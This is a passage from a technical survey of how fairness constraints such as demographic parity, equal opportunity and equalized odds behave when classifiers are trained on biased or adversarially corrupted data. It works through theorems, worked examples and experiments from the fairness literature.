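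Without a constraint, the firm accepts people whose chance of being qualified exceeds some level c, which is one half if gains and losses are equal. Under demographic parity, Liao and Naghizadeh show that the two cut-offs satisfy

(1 − r)s_A + r · s_B = c,

where s_A and s_B are the chances of being qualified right at each group's cut-off. The firm can be too strict with one group and too lenient with the other, provided the two balance out. The equation for equal opportunity is similar, but averages the reciprocals 1/s_A and 1/s_B and weights them by the number of qualified people in each group.

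The first bias they study is the familiar one, in which an earlier decision-maker marks a share ν of Group B's qualified people as unqualified. Their Proposition 1 has three findings that matter here:

- Both groups' cut-offs rise.
- The classifier trained under demographic parity or equal opportunity still satisfies that criterion on the true population, while one trained to have equal false positive rates does not.
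- Under demographic parity and equal opportunity, the firm's profit is never higher than it would have been under the same criterion with sound data. Under equal false positive rates it can move either way.

So a classifier can still meet a fairness criterion when the bias has made its decisions worse. Take two identical groups with c = 1/2, r = 1/4 and ν = 0.4. Under either demographic parity or equal opportunity, the equations give both groups a cut-off of c/(1 − rν), a true chance of 55.6%. The firm treats the groups equally, but it wrongly rejects everyone in both whose chance lies between 50% and 55.6%.

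That is still much better than plain training, which leaves Group A's cut-off at 50% and raises Group B's to 83%. If people's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, h* is right 75% of the time, compared with 74.7% for training with either constraint and 72.2% for plain training. Without a gap around the cut-off, training with either constraint therefore loses a little accuracy under moderate bias instead of none.

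Demographic parity can do worse than equal opportunity. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that if few enough of Group B's members are qualified, a small amount of mislabelling moves that group's cut-off further under demographic parity than under equal opportunity.

They also notice that a fairness constraint has the side effect of giving the firm a reason to fix bad labels in Group B. Without the constraint, those labels never change decisions about Group A, so a firm with few customers from Group B has little reason to clean up that group's records. The constraint makes the bad labels harm decisions about Group A as well.

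In their second bias, the earlier decision-maker favours Group A by recording some of its unqualified people as qualified. Demographic parity and equal false positive rates still work in this case, but equal opportunity in general does not, because only the recorded negatives are a clean sample, as with the lenient assessor in the section on equalized odds.

The third bias affects scores instead of labels. The records misstate the scores of people in Group B, but the firm later applies its rule to correct scores.

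| Bias | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's positives recorded as negative | survives | survives | fails |
| Group A's negatives recorded as positive | survives | fails in general | survives |
| Group B's scores mismeasured | fails in general | survives if qualified people's scores are right | survives if unqualified people's scores are right |

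Equalized odds requires both of the last two columns, so it generally fails under each bias. Demographic parity depends only on the distribution of scores, so it fails when the scores are mismeasured.

Suppose a faulty test took ten points off every past score in Group B, and the groups are otherwise identical. With Group A's cut-off at 70, equal acceptance rates in the records put Group B's cut-off at 60. If the firm then repairs the test, a cut-off of 60 accepts too many people from Group B, and parity fails in that group's favour. If the test stays faulty, 60 is the right cut-off, and plain training would have found it without a constraint, since the labels are sound. (Liao and Naghizadeh cite uniformly understated scores as a case where people in Group B look less qualified at a given score than they are. The effect runs the other way: someone with a recorded 60 is really a 70, so the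 records make a score of 60 look better than it is.)

### What a fair world would look like

Since so much depends on whether the groups really differ and whether the labels are right, some researchers start from those assumptions and derive the criterion from them. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision ought to depend on from the measurements available. A college may care about applicants' ability and determination, which make up what they call the construct space, but it sees only grades and test scores, the observed space. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about it. They describe two:

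- **"What you see is what you get":** the measurements are close to the real qualities.
- **"We're all equal":** the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, so large differences in the measurements come from bias.

They prove that under the first assumption, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly is fair to individuals. Under the second, a rule that gives the groups similar outcomes avoids discrimination between them.

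The second assumption can also be read as a decision to disregard a real difference between the groups. A college might accept that the groups differ in preparation today but disregard the difference because applicants did not choose their schools. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but the distinction matters for recovering h*. If the groups really do differ in the outcome the classifier predicts, disregarding the difference may be just, but it will not make the predictions more accurate.

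Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, connect these worldviews to fairness criteria. They define a model as amplifying disparity if its acceptance rates differ between groups by more than the groups' real qualities do. A worldview supports a criterion if, under that worldview, every model that meets the criterion avoids amplification and a perfect predictor meets it. By this standard, "we're all equal" supports demographic parity, and "what you see is what you get" supports equalized odds.

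They also calculate the harm from choosing the wrong criterion. If the groups differ, demographic parity limits the average of the two groups' accuracies to 1 minus half the difference in their true base rates. With base rates of 50% and 30%, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can exceed 90% average accuracy, even with perfect features. If the labels are wrong, a model can satisfy equalized odds and still amplify disparity.

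The standard suits perfect predictors better than realistic ones. In the first example above, with η = 0.2, the groups' true base rates are 50% and 38%, a difference of 12 points, while h* accepts 50% and 30%, a difference of 20 points. So h*, the most accurate rule, amplifies disparity by Yeom and Tschantz's definition. In the basic model, the difference in acceptance rates under h* is the difference in base rates divided by 1 − 2η, so h* amplifies disparity whenever there is noise and the groups differ.

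The two worldviews also leave out the case where the groups differ and the labels are wrong. Suppose there is no noise, the true base rates are 50% and 30%, the groups are the same size, and 60% of Group B's positives are recorded as negatives. Equal opportunity still returns the perfect classifier, h*, because with 1,000 people in each group h* makes 180 recorded errors in total, against 620 for rejecting everyone. Asking whether the labels as a whole are trustworthy is therefore too coarse, since it is enough for one of the two recorded labels, here the positive one, to be trustworthy.

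Yeom and Tschantz concede that both worldviews are unlikely to be true, and propose a family of intermediate ones. Each is defined by a number α between 0 and 1, the share of the recorded difference between the groups that is real. The corresponding test allows acceptance rates to differ by at most α times the recorded difference. In the previous example, the recorded base rates are 50% and 12%, and 20 points of that 38-point difference are real, so α is 20/38, or about 0.53. Training under that limit also returns h*. But α has to come from outside the data, and a value that is too low limits accuracy in the same way as demographic parity, which is the case α = 0. Yeom and Tschantz offer these tests as a starting point for investigating a model, and decline to supply a method for enforcing them because they think enforcement would treat only the symptom.

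*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) goes further, arguing that individual and group fairness measures both have variants for either worldview, so people who argue about which measure to use are usually disagreeing about what the world is like.

### When only the mix of people is wrong

Some of these disagreements are easier to settle if the data is wrong only in its subgroup proportions. Maity and colleagues study this case, which they call subpopulation shift. A classifier's error rate within each subgroup is then the same in the training data and the target population.

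Their simplest theorem concerns a constraint that gives two groups equal error rates. Suppose plain training errs on 10% of the majority and 30% of the minority, and constrained training on 18% of each. The constraint lowers the overall error rate if the majority's share of the target population is below

(30 − 18)/(30 − 10) = 60%.

The majority group's share of the training data, whether 70% or 95%, affects which two classifiers training produces. After training, only the target population's composition matters. The engineer can measure all the error rates in the formula on the biased data and needs only the population shares from another source.

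The same calculation works for missing examples under equal opportunity, with four subgroups defined by group and label. In the earlier example, with groups of 1,000 and η = 0.2, h* accepts 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. If 80% of Group B's positives are missing and no label is wrong, plain training rejects all of Group B. Equal opportunity keeps h* for Group B and lowers Group A's true positive rate to 63%, as it did with mislabelling. The engineer can measure each classifier's true and false positive rates on the biased records, because random removal doesn't change them. In Group A, where the records also give the right base rate, the constraint adds 63 errors per 1,000 people. In Group B, it correctly accepts 63% of the positives but wrongly accepts 10% of the negatives. The constraint reduces total errors if Group B's true base rate is above about 22%.

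That base rate is 11% in the biased records, so an engineer who relied on them would reject the constraint. The true base rate is 38%, and the constraint raises accuracy from 71% to 76.8%. To decide correctly, the engineer needs only enough outside evidence to say that the true base rate is above 22%. This method fails when the labels are wrong, because the measured error rates are then wrong too.

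### Which assumptions the data can test

*How to be fair?* examines whether biased data can reveal what kind of fair world and what kind of bias produced it. It considers two fair worlds. In the first, the groups have equal base rates. In the second, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group, though one group may have better features on average. (The paper calls the second world "We're All Equal", but Friedler and colleagues' axiom of that name is closer to the first.) The bias either changes labels or removes people, at random given a person's group and true label, and each combination of fair world and bias leaves a different trace in the data.

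| Fair world | Bias | What the records must look like |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Wrong labels | The two groups' ranges of possible true base rates overlap |
| Equal base rates | Missing people | Anything |
| Same features, same chance | Wrong labels | One group's recorded chances are a linear function of the other's |
| Same features, same chance | Missing people | The odds of a positive label differ between the groups by a constant factor |

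The first row relies on random mislabelling making it impossible to predict labels with certainty. If 90% of the people with some combination of features have a positive label, and labelling errors only turn positives into negatives, then at most 10% of the people with those features who are actually positive were mislabelled. Because the errors don't depend on features, the same limit applies to the whole group. A similar argument limits errors in the other direction, and the two limits give a range for the true base rate.

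An invented data set in the paper shows how the tests work:

| Degree | Men with a positive label | Women with a positive label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |

If the proportions are exact, all men with doctorates are positive and all men with bachelor's degrees are negative. None of the men's labels can then be wrong, so their true base rate is 45/63, or 71%. The women's true base rate could be anywhere from 27% to 41%, so the two groups' base rates cannot be equal if the labelling errors are random.

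The data fit the second fair world. At every level of education, the women's recorded chance is two thirds of the men's, as it would be if a third of the women's positives were mislabelled. Missing people could not have produced this pattern, because the women's odds would then differ from the men's by the same factor at every level, and no factor can turn the infinite odds of men with doctorates into the finite odds of women with doctorates.

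On this reading, h* accepts everyone with a master's degree or a doctorate. It has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity permits it. It accepts 84% of the men and 46% of the women, so demographic parity would exclude it. Equalized odds would too, since the measured false positive rates are 44% and 26%. But an engineer who believed this reading would not need a constraint. The best rule would be the same for both groups, and training without the sex column would find it, because the men's unbiased labels outnumber the women's biased ones.

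The data cannot confirm this reading, however, because the same numbers would appear if every label were right and women with these degrees really did succeed less often. The tests can rule out a combination of assumptions, but several combinations usually remain possible. In a second invented data set in the paper, the groups could have equal base rates and some wrong labels, but the shared base rate could be anything from one third to two thirds, and different values can imply different cut-offs.

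Outside knowledge makes the tests stronger. In the population with η = 0.2 and acceptance shares of 50% and 30%, the true base rates are 50% in Group A and 38% in Group B. After half of Group B's positives have been mislabelled, the possible ranges for these rates are 37.5% to 62.5% in Group A and 10% to 47.5% in Group B. The ranges overlap, so the test fails to reject equal base rates. An engineer who knows that Group A's labels are sound can replace that group's range with exactly 50%. This is outside Group B's range, so the test now correctly rejects equal base rates.

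If people might be missing at unknown rates, no data set can contradict equal base rates, because some pattern of removal always explains the difference. But the engineer can often check whether people are missing. Labelling errors don't change anyone's features, so if the features of Group B in the records differ from those in a representative sample of Group B, some process has removed people selectively. The sample doesn't need labels. *How to be fair?* uses the same property to explain why, in Wick and colleagues' simulations, a method that checked demographic parity on unbiased, unlabelled data withstood selection bias when competing methods did not.

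All of these tests assume that the recorded chances are known exactly, but a real data set may have only eight women with master's degrees. They also assume that the bias does not depend on features, which no one can establish from the records alone. In the hiring example with borderline candidates, Group A's recorded chances were 90%, 60% and 30%, and Group B's were 90%, 20% and 30%. These chances would fail the linear test, so an engineer who was sure that the groups were alike could detect that the errors were not random. An engineer who thought the groups might differ could not tell whether the manager was wrongly failing Group B's borderline candidates or those candidates really did fail more often.

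## When the corruption of the data can take any form

The proofs so far assume that the bias has a known form, but often an engineer knows only that a small share of the records is wrong. Learning theorists study this situation with the malicious noise model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training record has a chance α of being controlled by an adversary, who can replace its features, group and label with anything. The adversary knows the true population, the other records and the training method. A guarantee against this adversary also covers any accidental corruption of the same random share of records.

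Without a fairness constraint, the damage is limited. Kearns and Li showed in 1988 that a learner can guarantee an error rate ε only if α, the fraction of records the adversary controls, is below ε/(1 + ε). *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates this limit. The adversary can therefore force an error rate of α/(1 − α), or 1.01% when α is 1%, and plain training does no worse than that. A fairness constraint may give the adversary more power, because it ties decisions about a large group to a few records from a small group.

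### Learners that must choose from a fixed class

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied proper learners, which must output a classifier from a given class. Their first theorem concerns demographic parity. For any α below one half and any share r of Group B up to one half, there is a class of classifiers that defeats every proper learner. Whatever the learner does, some population and some adversary exist for which, with probability at least one half, its classifier is worse than the best one in the class on both of these measures:

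- its error rate is higher by at least α/(1 − α), and
- its gap in acceptance rates, measured on the true population, is wider by at least α/[2r(1 − r)(1 − α)].

More data does not help. When 1% of the data is corrupted (α = 1%), the added error is about one percentage point whatever the size of Group B. The added gap is 5.6 points if Group B is 10% of the population and 26 points if it is 2%, and it can reach 100 points if Group B is 0.5%. Both the added error and the added gap have a ceiling, but it matters only when Group B is tiny.

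The proof uses two populations that the adversary can make look the same. In an example with α = 1% and r = 10%, nearly everyone has one of two common profiles, one belonging to Group A with positive labels and the other to Group B with negative labels. Two rare profiles, X and Y, each cover about 0.5% of people. In the first population, X people are positive members of Group B and Y people are negative members of Group A. In the second population, these are swapped. The class contains only two classifiers. Both accept the common Group A profile and reject the common Group B profile, but one accepts X and rejects Y, while the other accepts Y and rejects X. Each classifies everyone correctly in one population and gets both rare profiles wrong in the other.

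The adversary uses its 1% of the data for records of X and Y people with the group and label they would have in the other population. The two populations then produce identical data, in which half the records of each rare profile have the group and label from one population and half have those from the other. A learner cannot tell which population the data came from, so in at least one of them it picks the wrong classifier at least half the time.

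The example is contrived, since even the right classifier accepts 99% of Group A and 5% of Group B. The theorem also does not apply to classes that contain a constant classifier, because a learner can then always be fair by accepting everyone. It rules out only a guarantee that works for every class.

For equal opportunity, Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result in which the added gap is α/[2(1 − α)r⁺], where r⁺ is the share of the population that is both in Group B and positive. If Group B is 10% of the population and a fifth of its members are positive, r⁺ is 2%, and an adversary who controls 1% of the records can widen the gap in true positive rates by 25 points. In other constructions, the adversary widens the gap while leaving the learner's accuracy at its best possible value, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

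They also give learners whose losses grow at the same rates, which shows that the lower bounds have the right order. But the constants differ greatly. For α = 1%, r = 10% and unlimited data, the lower bound on added error plus added gap under demographic parity is 6.6 points, while the upper bound guaranteed for their learner is 95 points.

### Adding randomness

Blum and Stangl returned to the subject with two co-authors in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023). They let the learner modify any classifier in the class so that, with some probability, it ignores a person's features and accepts or rejects at random. These probabilities can differ between the groups. The classifier must satisfy the criterion exactly on the corrupted data, but it is judged by its accuracy on the true population. It is compared with the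 most accurate classifier in the class that satisfies the criterion on the true population, which is h* in the examples below.

Randomness matters because slight corruption of the data can make a good classifier violate an exact fairness constraint. Suppose the class contains only h* and the rule that rejects everyone. If a few false records give h* slightly unequal acceptance rates, demographic parity excludes it and leaves only the useless rule. A learner that can randomize keeps h* and changes a few decisions to close the gap. Konstantinov and Lampert's theorem gives a loss of accuracy of order α, though unfairness can stay large. Blum and colleagues instead describe it as showing a loss of accuracy that stays constant however small α is. The two-rule class does lose a constant amount of accuracy when the learner must be exactly fair on the corrupted data.

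Suppose there are 10,000 training records and α is 1%, so the adversary controls 100 of them. Group B is 10% of the population, half of each group is positive, and the features predict outcomes perfectly. The adversary turns its records into members of Group B that have the features of that group's negatives but positive labels.

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted by h* | 4,455 | 0 |
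| Group A, rejected by h* | 0 | 4,455 |
| Group B, accepted by h* | 495 | 0 |
| Group B, rejected by h* | 100 (all false) | 495 |

Plain training ignores the false records, because 495 genuine negatives outvote them, and returns h*. The attack comes from the proof for equal opportunity in Blum and colleagues; applying all the criteria to the same records gives these results:

| Training | Cheapest way to satisfy the criterion | Accuracy on the true population |
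|---|---|---|
| Plain | none needed | 100% |
| Demographic parity | also accept 8% of Group B's negatives | 99.6% |
| Equal opportunity | accept everyone in Group B | 95% |
| Equalized odds | reject 17% of Group A's positives | 92.4% |

**Demographic parity.** The acceptance rate of h* in Group B falls to 495/1,090, or 45.4%, against 50% in Group A. Accepting 50 more of the 595 people whom h* rejects closes the gap, and any 50 will do. In general, the adversary can move a group's acceptance rate by at most

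α/[(1 − α)r + α],

where r is that group's share of the population. At α = 1% this is 9 points for a group of 10% and 50 points for a group of 1%. The smaller the group, the more its rate can move, but the fewer people the correction affects. The number of changed decisions is r times the shift, which is always below α/(1 − α).

Blum and colleagues sum this limit over both groups and get 2α/(1 − α), or 2.02 points. This counts the adversary's records twice, although each can belong to only one group. If they are counted once, the corrected classifier is within 1.01 points of h*. But training must choose a classifier by its errors on corrupted records, which can increase the loss by up to another 1.01 points, so 2.02 points is a fair limit for the whole procedure. The loss is of order α, as it is without a fairness constraint.

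Equal Opportunity compares true positive rates. Group B now has 595 recorded positives, and h* accepts 495 of them, so its measured rate there is 83% instead of 100%. Coin flips help much less here, because raising the measured rate requires accepting the 100 falsely recorded positives, which have the same features as 495 genuine negatives. Blum and colleagues compare finding them to looking for a needle in a haystack. Accepting everyone with those features makes 495 errors. The alternative is to lower Group A's rate to 83%, which means rejecting 749 good candidates. Training selects the first option because it makes fewer errors, and the resulting classifier wrongly accepts every negative in Group B, or 5% of the population.

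When Group B is a share r of the population, the first option loses r/2 and the second roughly α/r, so the first loses little when Group B is tiny and the second loses little when it is large. With this attack and α = 1%, the loss is 0.5 percentage points if Group B is 1% of the population, 5 points at 10%, 2.2 at 30% and 1.0 at 50%. The loss is largest when the two options lose about the same amount, and r and the loss are then both of the order of √α. Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid losing about √α/2 in the example with r = √α, and that randomized classifiers never lose more than a constant times √α. The constant grows if positives are rare, so they assume that each group has a reasonable share of them, such as 5%.

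Equalized odds rules out accepting everyone in Group B, because Group A would then also need a false positive rate of 100%. Training instead produces a classifier that rejects a sixth of Group A's positives.

A different attack does far more damage. Suppose Group B is 1% of the population, with 99 genuine records, and the adversary copies each one with its label reversed. Every set of features in Group B now belongs equally often to a positive and a negative, so any classifier's true positive rate there equals its false positive rate. Equalized odds then requires the two rates to be equal in Group A as well, which makes the classifier no better than a coin flip and reduces accuracy from 100% to about 50%. A smaller α does not reduce the loss if Group B shrinks with it, so Blum and colleagues describe the loss as constant. On the same records, a classifier satisfying equal opportunity would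 accept all of Group B and lose half a percentage point of accuracy.

Equalized odds is also fragile when the errors are in the features rather than the training records. In an example from *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026), a classifier sees one signal about each person's outcome but does not see which of two equal groups the person belongs to. If the signal is wrong for 1% of people in each group, the best classifier errs 1% of the time, with or without equalized odds. If the signal is always right in one group and wrong for 2% of the other, it is still wrong for 1% of people overall, and the best unconstrained classifier still errs 1% of the time. But only classifiers that ignore the signal satisfy equalized odds exactly, and they are wrong half the time. This result depends on the classifier not seeing the group. If it did, it could satisfy equalized odds by reversing 2% of its decisions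 at random in the group with the accurate signal, for an overall error of 2%.

### How much randomness is needed

Coin flips are hard to defend to a rejected applicant, so it matters how many a classifier needs. *Optimal Fair Learning Robust to Adversarial Distribution Shift* (Agarwal, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) studies the most accurate classifier that satisfies a given fairness criterion. If the classifier has to be deterministic, small corruptions of the data can change its accuracy greatly. If it may randomize, its accuracy is robust under demographic parity, equal opportunity and equal false positive rates, and it randomizes on at most one data point. In the demographic parity example above, that point is the profile shared by all of Group B's negatives. In a population with many different profiles, very few people would face a coin flip.

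Robustness under equal opportunity need not conflict with the √α rate. If the group sizes stay fixed while α shrinks, the loss in the example above eventually shrinks in proportion to α. The square root appears because the proof uses the worst group size for each α.

Randomness also helps without a fairness constraint. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that it halves the best achievable error under malicious noise from α/(1 − α), to about 0.5% at α = 1%. So the loss grows with α in the same way under demographic parity as in unconstrained learning, though its size may differ. Blanc also finds that multiaccuracy, a fairness criterion that requires predictions to be unbiased on average across many subgroups, is equivalent to learning with optimal error when an adversary corrupts only labels.

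### Why the ranking changes

Equal opportunity is the more reliable remedy in Blum and Stangl's model, but against an adversary demographic parity has the better guarantee. The number of wrong records explains little of this. Take 4,000 records with a Group B of 25%, perfect features and half of each group positive, and let 250 records be wrong:

- If the 250 are randomly chosen positives from Group B with negative labels, training under equal opportunity returns h* and loses nothing.
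- If an adversary replaces 250 records with false positives that look like Group B's negatives, equal opportunity loses 12.5 points and demographic parity 2.2.

Random mislabelling leaves a representative sample of the positives. The adversary instead adds falsely labelled positives where h* rejects people, and under equal opportunity these count as good candidates whom h* has missed. If genuine positives are rare, the adversary needs to add only a few. When Group B makes up 10% of the records and one in twenty of its members is positive, an adversary with 1% of the records can shift the group's measured true positive rate by up to 67 points, but its acceptance rate by only 9. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so the adversary has to outweigh the whole group, not just its positives.

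These guarantees are useful only when few records are wrong. In the hiring example, mislabelling a third of Group B's positives gives 300 of the 3,600 records, or about 8%, the wrong label. The worst-case bound on the loss under demographic parity would then be 18 points, even though training returns h*. An engineer who has good reason to think the errors are random and run in one direction gives up a lot by preparing for an adversary.

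Real bias can also be worse than malicious noise because a prejudiced manager chooses whom to mark down, whereas the adversary in this model gets a random set of records to spoil. The nasty noise model lets the adversary choose the records. Without fairness constraints, the best achievable error under that model is about 2α for deterministic classifiers, and Blanc shows that it is 1.5α for randomized ones. The lower bounds of Konstantinov and Lampert still apply because this adversary is stronger, but they do not show whether it can do more damage to fairness. Konstantinov and Lampert point out that all their impossibility results assume a learner with a single data set of unknown quality, and that even a small set of verified records can help considerably.

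## Experiments with bias added on purpose

The theorems assume unlimited data, exactly satisfied constraints and training that always finds the best classifier. To test the constraints without these assumptions, researchers start with data they treat as correct and set part of it aside. They corrupt the rest in a known way, for instance by deleting 60% of Group B's positives. They then train classifiers on the corrupted data, with and without a constraint, and score them on the part they set aside. Because they add the bias themselves, they can vary it while holding everything else fixed.

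In nearly all of these experiments, a computer chooses which records to corrupt at random, with a probability that depends only on a person's group and label. The theorems already assume bias of this kind, so the experiments test whether the theorems hold with small samples and real features, but cannot establish that real bias behaves the same way.

Real data may also be biased before researchers add more bias. Liao and Naghizadeh reply that if the existing bias is of the same type, the experiment only increases its amount. If 20% of Group B's positives were already mislabelled and the researcher relabels 30% of the remainder, the total is 44%. Conclusions about trends would then still hold. But the test labels still contain the original 20%, so a classifier that judged those people correctly would be marked wrong. Synthetic populations avoid this problem, but they don't have real features.

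### How much damage there is to repair

In their 2025 experiments, Ceccon and colleagues trained classifiers without any fairness constraint, so the results show the harm from biased data but not how well a constraint remedies it. They used logistic regression for records and neural networks for medical images. To bias the training data, they either removed members of the disadvantaged group regardless of label or relabelled some of the group's positives as negative. The table gives the gap between the groups' true positive rates on clean test data, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

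| Data (disadvantaged group) | No added bias | 80% of the group removed | 80% of its positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (women) | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Adult, US census incomes (women) | 8 | 9 | 52 |
| Adult (unmarried people) | 36 | 37 | 62 |
| Violent crime by community (non-white) | 33 | 30 | 62 |
| German credit (25 or younger) | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Skin photographs (dark skin) | 9 | 11 | 21 |
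| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 17 | 16 | 21 |
| Folktables, US employment (non-white) | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Even removing the whole group significantly widened the gap in only two rows, from 8 to 21 points for women in Adult and from 1 to 6 points for women in the X-ray data. This fits Blum and Stangl's model, where losing positives and negatives at the same rate does no harm if enough records remain. The results don't show what happens when mostly positives go missing, the case where plain training fails in theory.

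The effect of relabelling varies widely between data sets, which Ceccon and colleagues attribute to how well the other features predict a person's group. Their classifiers were not given group membership. In Adult, the crime data and the X-rays, a separate program could predict it almost perfectly from the other features, so the classifier could learn to reject Group B in particular. The predictions were much poorer in COMPAS and Folktables, so the classifier could not single out Group B. In Folktables, the bad labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups. The gap between the groups stayed small even though the classifier rejected more good candidates from each, so a small gap does not show that mislabelling did little harm.

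The experiments also tested whether it is better to leave a group with slightly wrong labels out of the training data. With 20% of the positives relabelled, omitting unmarried people from the Adult data set made the gap 13 points smaller, with a standard deviation of 6. Omission also did better on most of the other data sets, but the difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so the evidence for leaving people out comes mainly from Adult.

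### Demographic parity in simulated populations

Wick and colleagues tested whether a fairness constraint can undo such damage in a simulated population. The two groups in it have equal base rates, and people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label regardless of group. They added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias and compared six models. One was trained on the biased data without any correction. A model trained on unbiased data and one that guessed at random served as upper and lower reference points. A fourth reweighted the records before training. The last two added a training penalty equal to the squared gap in acceptance rates between the groups. One measured this gap on the biased records, and the other on a separate unbiased sample without labels.

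The score was F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted people who are really positive. *How to be fair?* reprints and explains the results. Under label bias, both penalties brought the classifier closer to the fair population. Under selection bias, the penalty based on the biased records overcorrected, so the classifier ended up favouring the group that the bias had harmed, and its F1 on fair data fell as the bias grew. With the penalty based on the unbiased sample, F1 stayed steady.

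The acceptance rate of h* predicts this pattern, since selective removal changes that rate and mislabelling does not. The simulation therefore contradicts both Blum and Stangl's dismissal of demographic parity under labelling bias and Sharma and Deshpande's theorem that it recovers h* when positives are missing.

As label bias increased, the F1 score of plain training on the biased test data first fell and then rose. Moderate relabelling makes the recorded labels hard to predict. But once nearly all of Group B's positives have a negative label, group membership alone predicts the label, and a classifier that rejects the whole group appears to perform very well on those records.

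Wick and colleagues concluded that fairness can often improve accuracy once the evaluation accounts for bias. A reviewer objected that all the data was synthetic and that it was not obvious how to gather unlabelled records free of the bias. The second objection matters more, because only the model that used such records withstood selection bias.

*How to be fair?* repeats the test on a different invented population. A program drew each person's group and label independently, so the base rates were equal, and then generated features from both. Adversarial debiasing imposed the constraint by training a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's output and penalizing the classifier when the predictions were correct. Over ten repetitions, this was the best method overall under label bias, but under selection bias it again overcorrected and lost accuracy.

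One competing method, which adjusts each feature separately until the groups look alike, was barely affected by either bias. The paper suggests that this may be an artefact of the simulation, which also generated each feature separately. The method might do worse on real data, where features depend on one another.

### Equalized odds with limited data

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* tests the theorem that equalized odds recovers h* when only positives are missing. Akpinar and colleagues built a population that meets the theorem's conditions, with 20% of people in Group B, equal base rates and 40% noise. Each person has three normally distributed features, and h* is a linear rule with different weights for each group. They deleted increasing shares of Group B's positives and trained logistic regression with and without the equalized odds constraint, repeating each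 setting 50 times.

The experiments measured how often a trained classifier and a benchmark classifier fitted to unbiased data made the same decision on clean test records. According to the theorem, the two should agree on 100% of records at every level of bias.

| Training records | Group B's positives left after 90% removal | Average agreement, all bias levels |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 3 | 83.7% |
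| 3,000 | about 30 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | about 300 | 98.2% |

The figures in the middle column follow from the set-up and explain most of the shortfall. Equalized odds compares true positive rates, and three people are too few to estimate a rate. With 300 records and 90% of the positives removed, agreement within Group B was only about 64%. The benchmark also contributes to the shortfall, since at the two smaller sizes even a classifier fitted to unbiased data fell well short of h*.

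With 40% noise, h* is right only 60% of the time, so each decision that differs from it reduces the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.2. At 30,000 records, the benchmark still disagrees with h* on 1.8% of decisions, which lowers its accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points. The high noise also makes h* hard to learn. Learning it would probably take far fewer records in a population with clearer outcomes, so 30,000 is not a general requirement.

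With 3,000 records, plain training came closer to the benchmark than constrained training when 20% or less of Group B's positives were missing. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the milder the bias, the more data the constraint needs before it is worth using. That makes sense, because estimating the constraint from few people adds error, and there is little to gain when the bias is mild.

Under the theorem, plain training with these values should return h* until a third of Group B's positives are missing, so a constraint should make no difference below that point. With 30,000 records, however, the constraint helped at almost every level of bias. Unlike the plain training in the proofs, logistic regression does not directly minimize the number of errors. It fits a smooth curve to each person's chance of a positive label, and each lost positive shifts the curve a little. The cut-off therefore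 starts to drift long before the majority label changes, which lets a constraint help earlier.

### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Akpinar and colleagues then dropped the assumptions one at a time, using 30,000 training records in each experiment. When h* accepted the same share of both groups, the constrained classifier matched it even with 40% of Group B's positives missing. When h* accepted 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B, the classifier's agreement with h* in Group B fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

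Equalized odds causes only part of the drop in agreement with h* on Group B. The criterion excludes h* here, because h* has true positive rates of 86% and 60% in the two groups. The linear program from the section on the worked population gives the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds. That classifier accepts everyone in Group B whom h* accepts, plus 42% of the others, so it agrees with h* on 79% of the group. The drop from 100% to 79% comes from the criterion, and the further drop to 42% comes from the training.

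A likely cause is that the model gives each group its own weights but makes them share one intercept. The best constrained classifier has a higher cut-off than h* in Group A and a lower one in Group B. Adjusting the shared intercept to improve one group's cut-off tends to make the other's worse.

The other departures have different explanations:

- **Removing members of Group B regardless of label.** Agreement in the group stayed above 90% for smaller amounts of removal and fell to 69% when 99% was gone. That leaves about 60 of 6,000 people. The theorem allows for this bias, so the failure is one of sample size.
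- **Different label noise in the two groups.** The criterion itself causes the drift away from h* described earlier, so more records would not help.
- **Erasing a feature.** When the researchers set one feature to zero for everybody in Group B, agreement fell to 63.5%. That feature carries most of the weight in Group B's best rule. A classifier that ignored it and weighted the other two perfectly would agree with h* on 63.4% of people, so the constrained classifier did about as well as the remaining information allowed.

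An approximate constraint sometimes did better than an exact one. The researchers' main method, grid search, weights fairness and accuracy equally when choosing among candidate classifiers. They compared it with the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which adjusts the cut-offs of a finished classifier until the rates match. In the population that met the theorem's assumptions, the two gave similar results. With unequal base rates or erased features, h* violated the criterion, and grid search stayed closer to h* because it allows a small violation in exchange for accuracy.

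The post-processing method also failed outright in some small samples. It needs a classifier that accepts at least one person and rejects at least one in each group. With 300 records, 5 of the 50 runs did not meet this condition at 90% removal, and 8 at 95%.

### Flipped labels in real records

Equal opportunity has the strongest theorem of the three criteria, but it has had less direct testing. Liao and Naghizadeh trained classifiers under all three on the Adult and German credit data. They flipped the labels of qualified members of the disadvantaged group (women in Adult, people under 30 in the German data), of unqualified members of the advantaged group, or of both. The experiments test whether a classifier that satisfies a criterion on the flipped labels still satisfies it on the original ones. They can't test recovery of h* as Blum and Stangl define it, because the base rates in these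 data sets differ between the groups.

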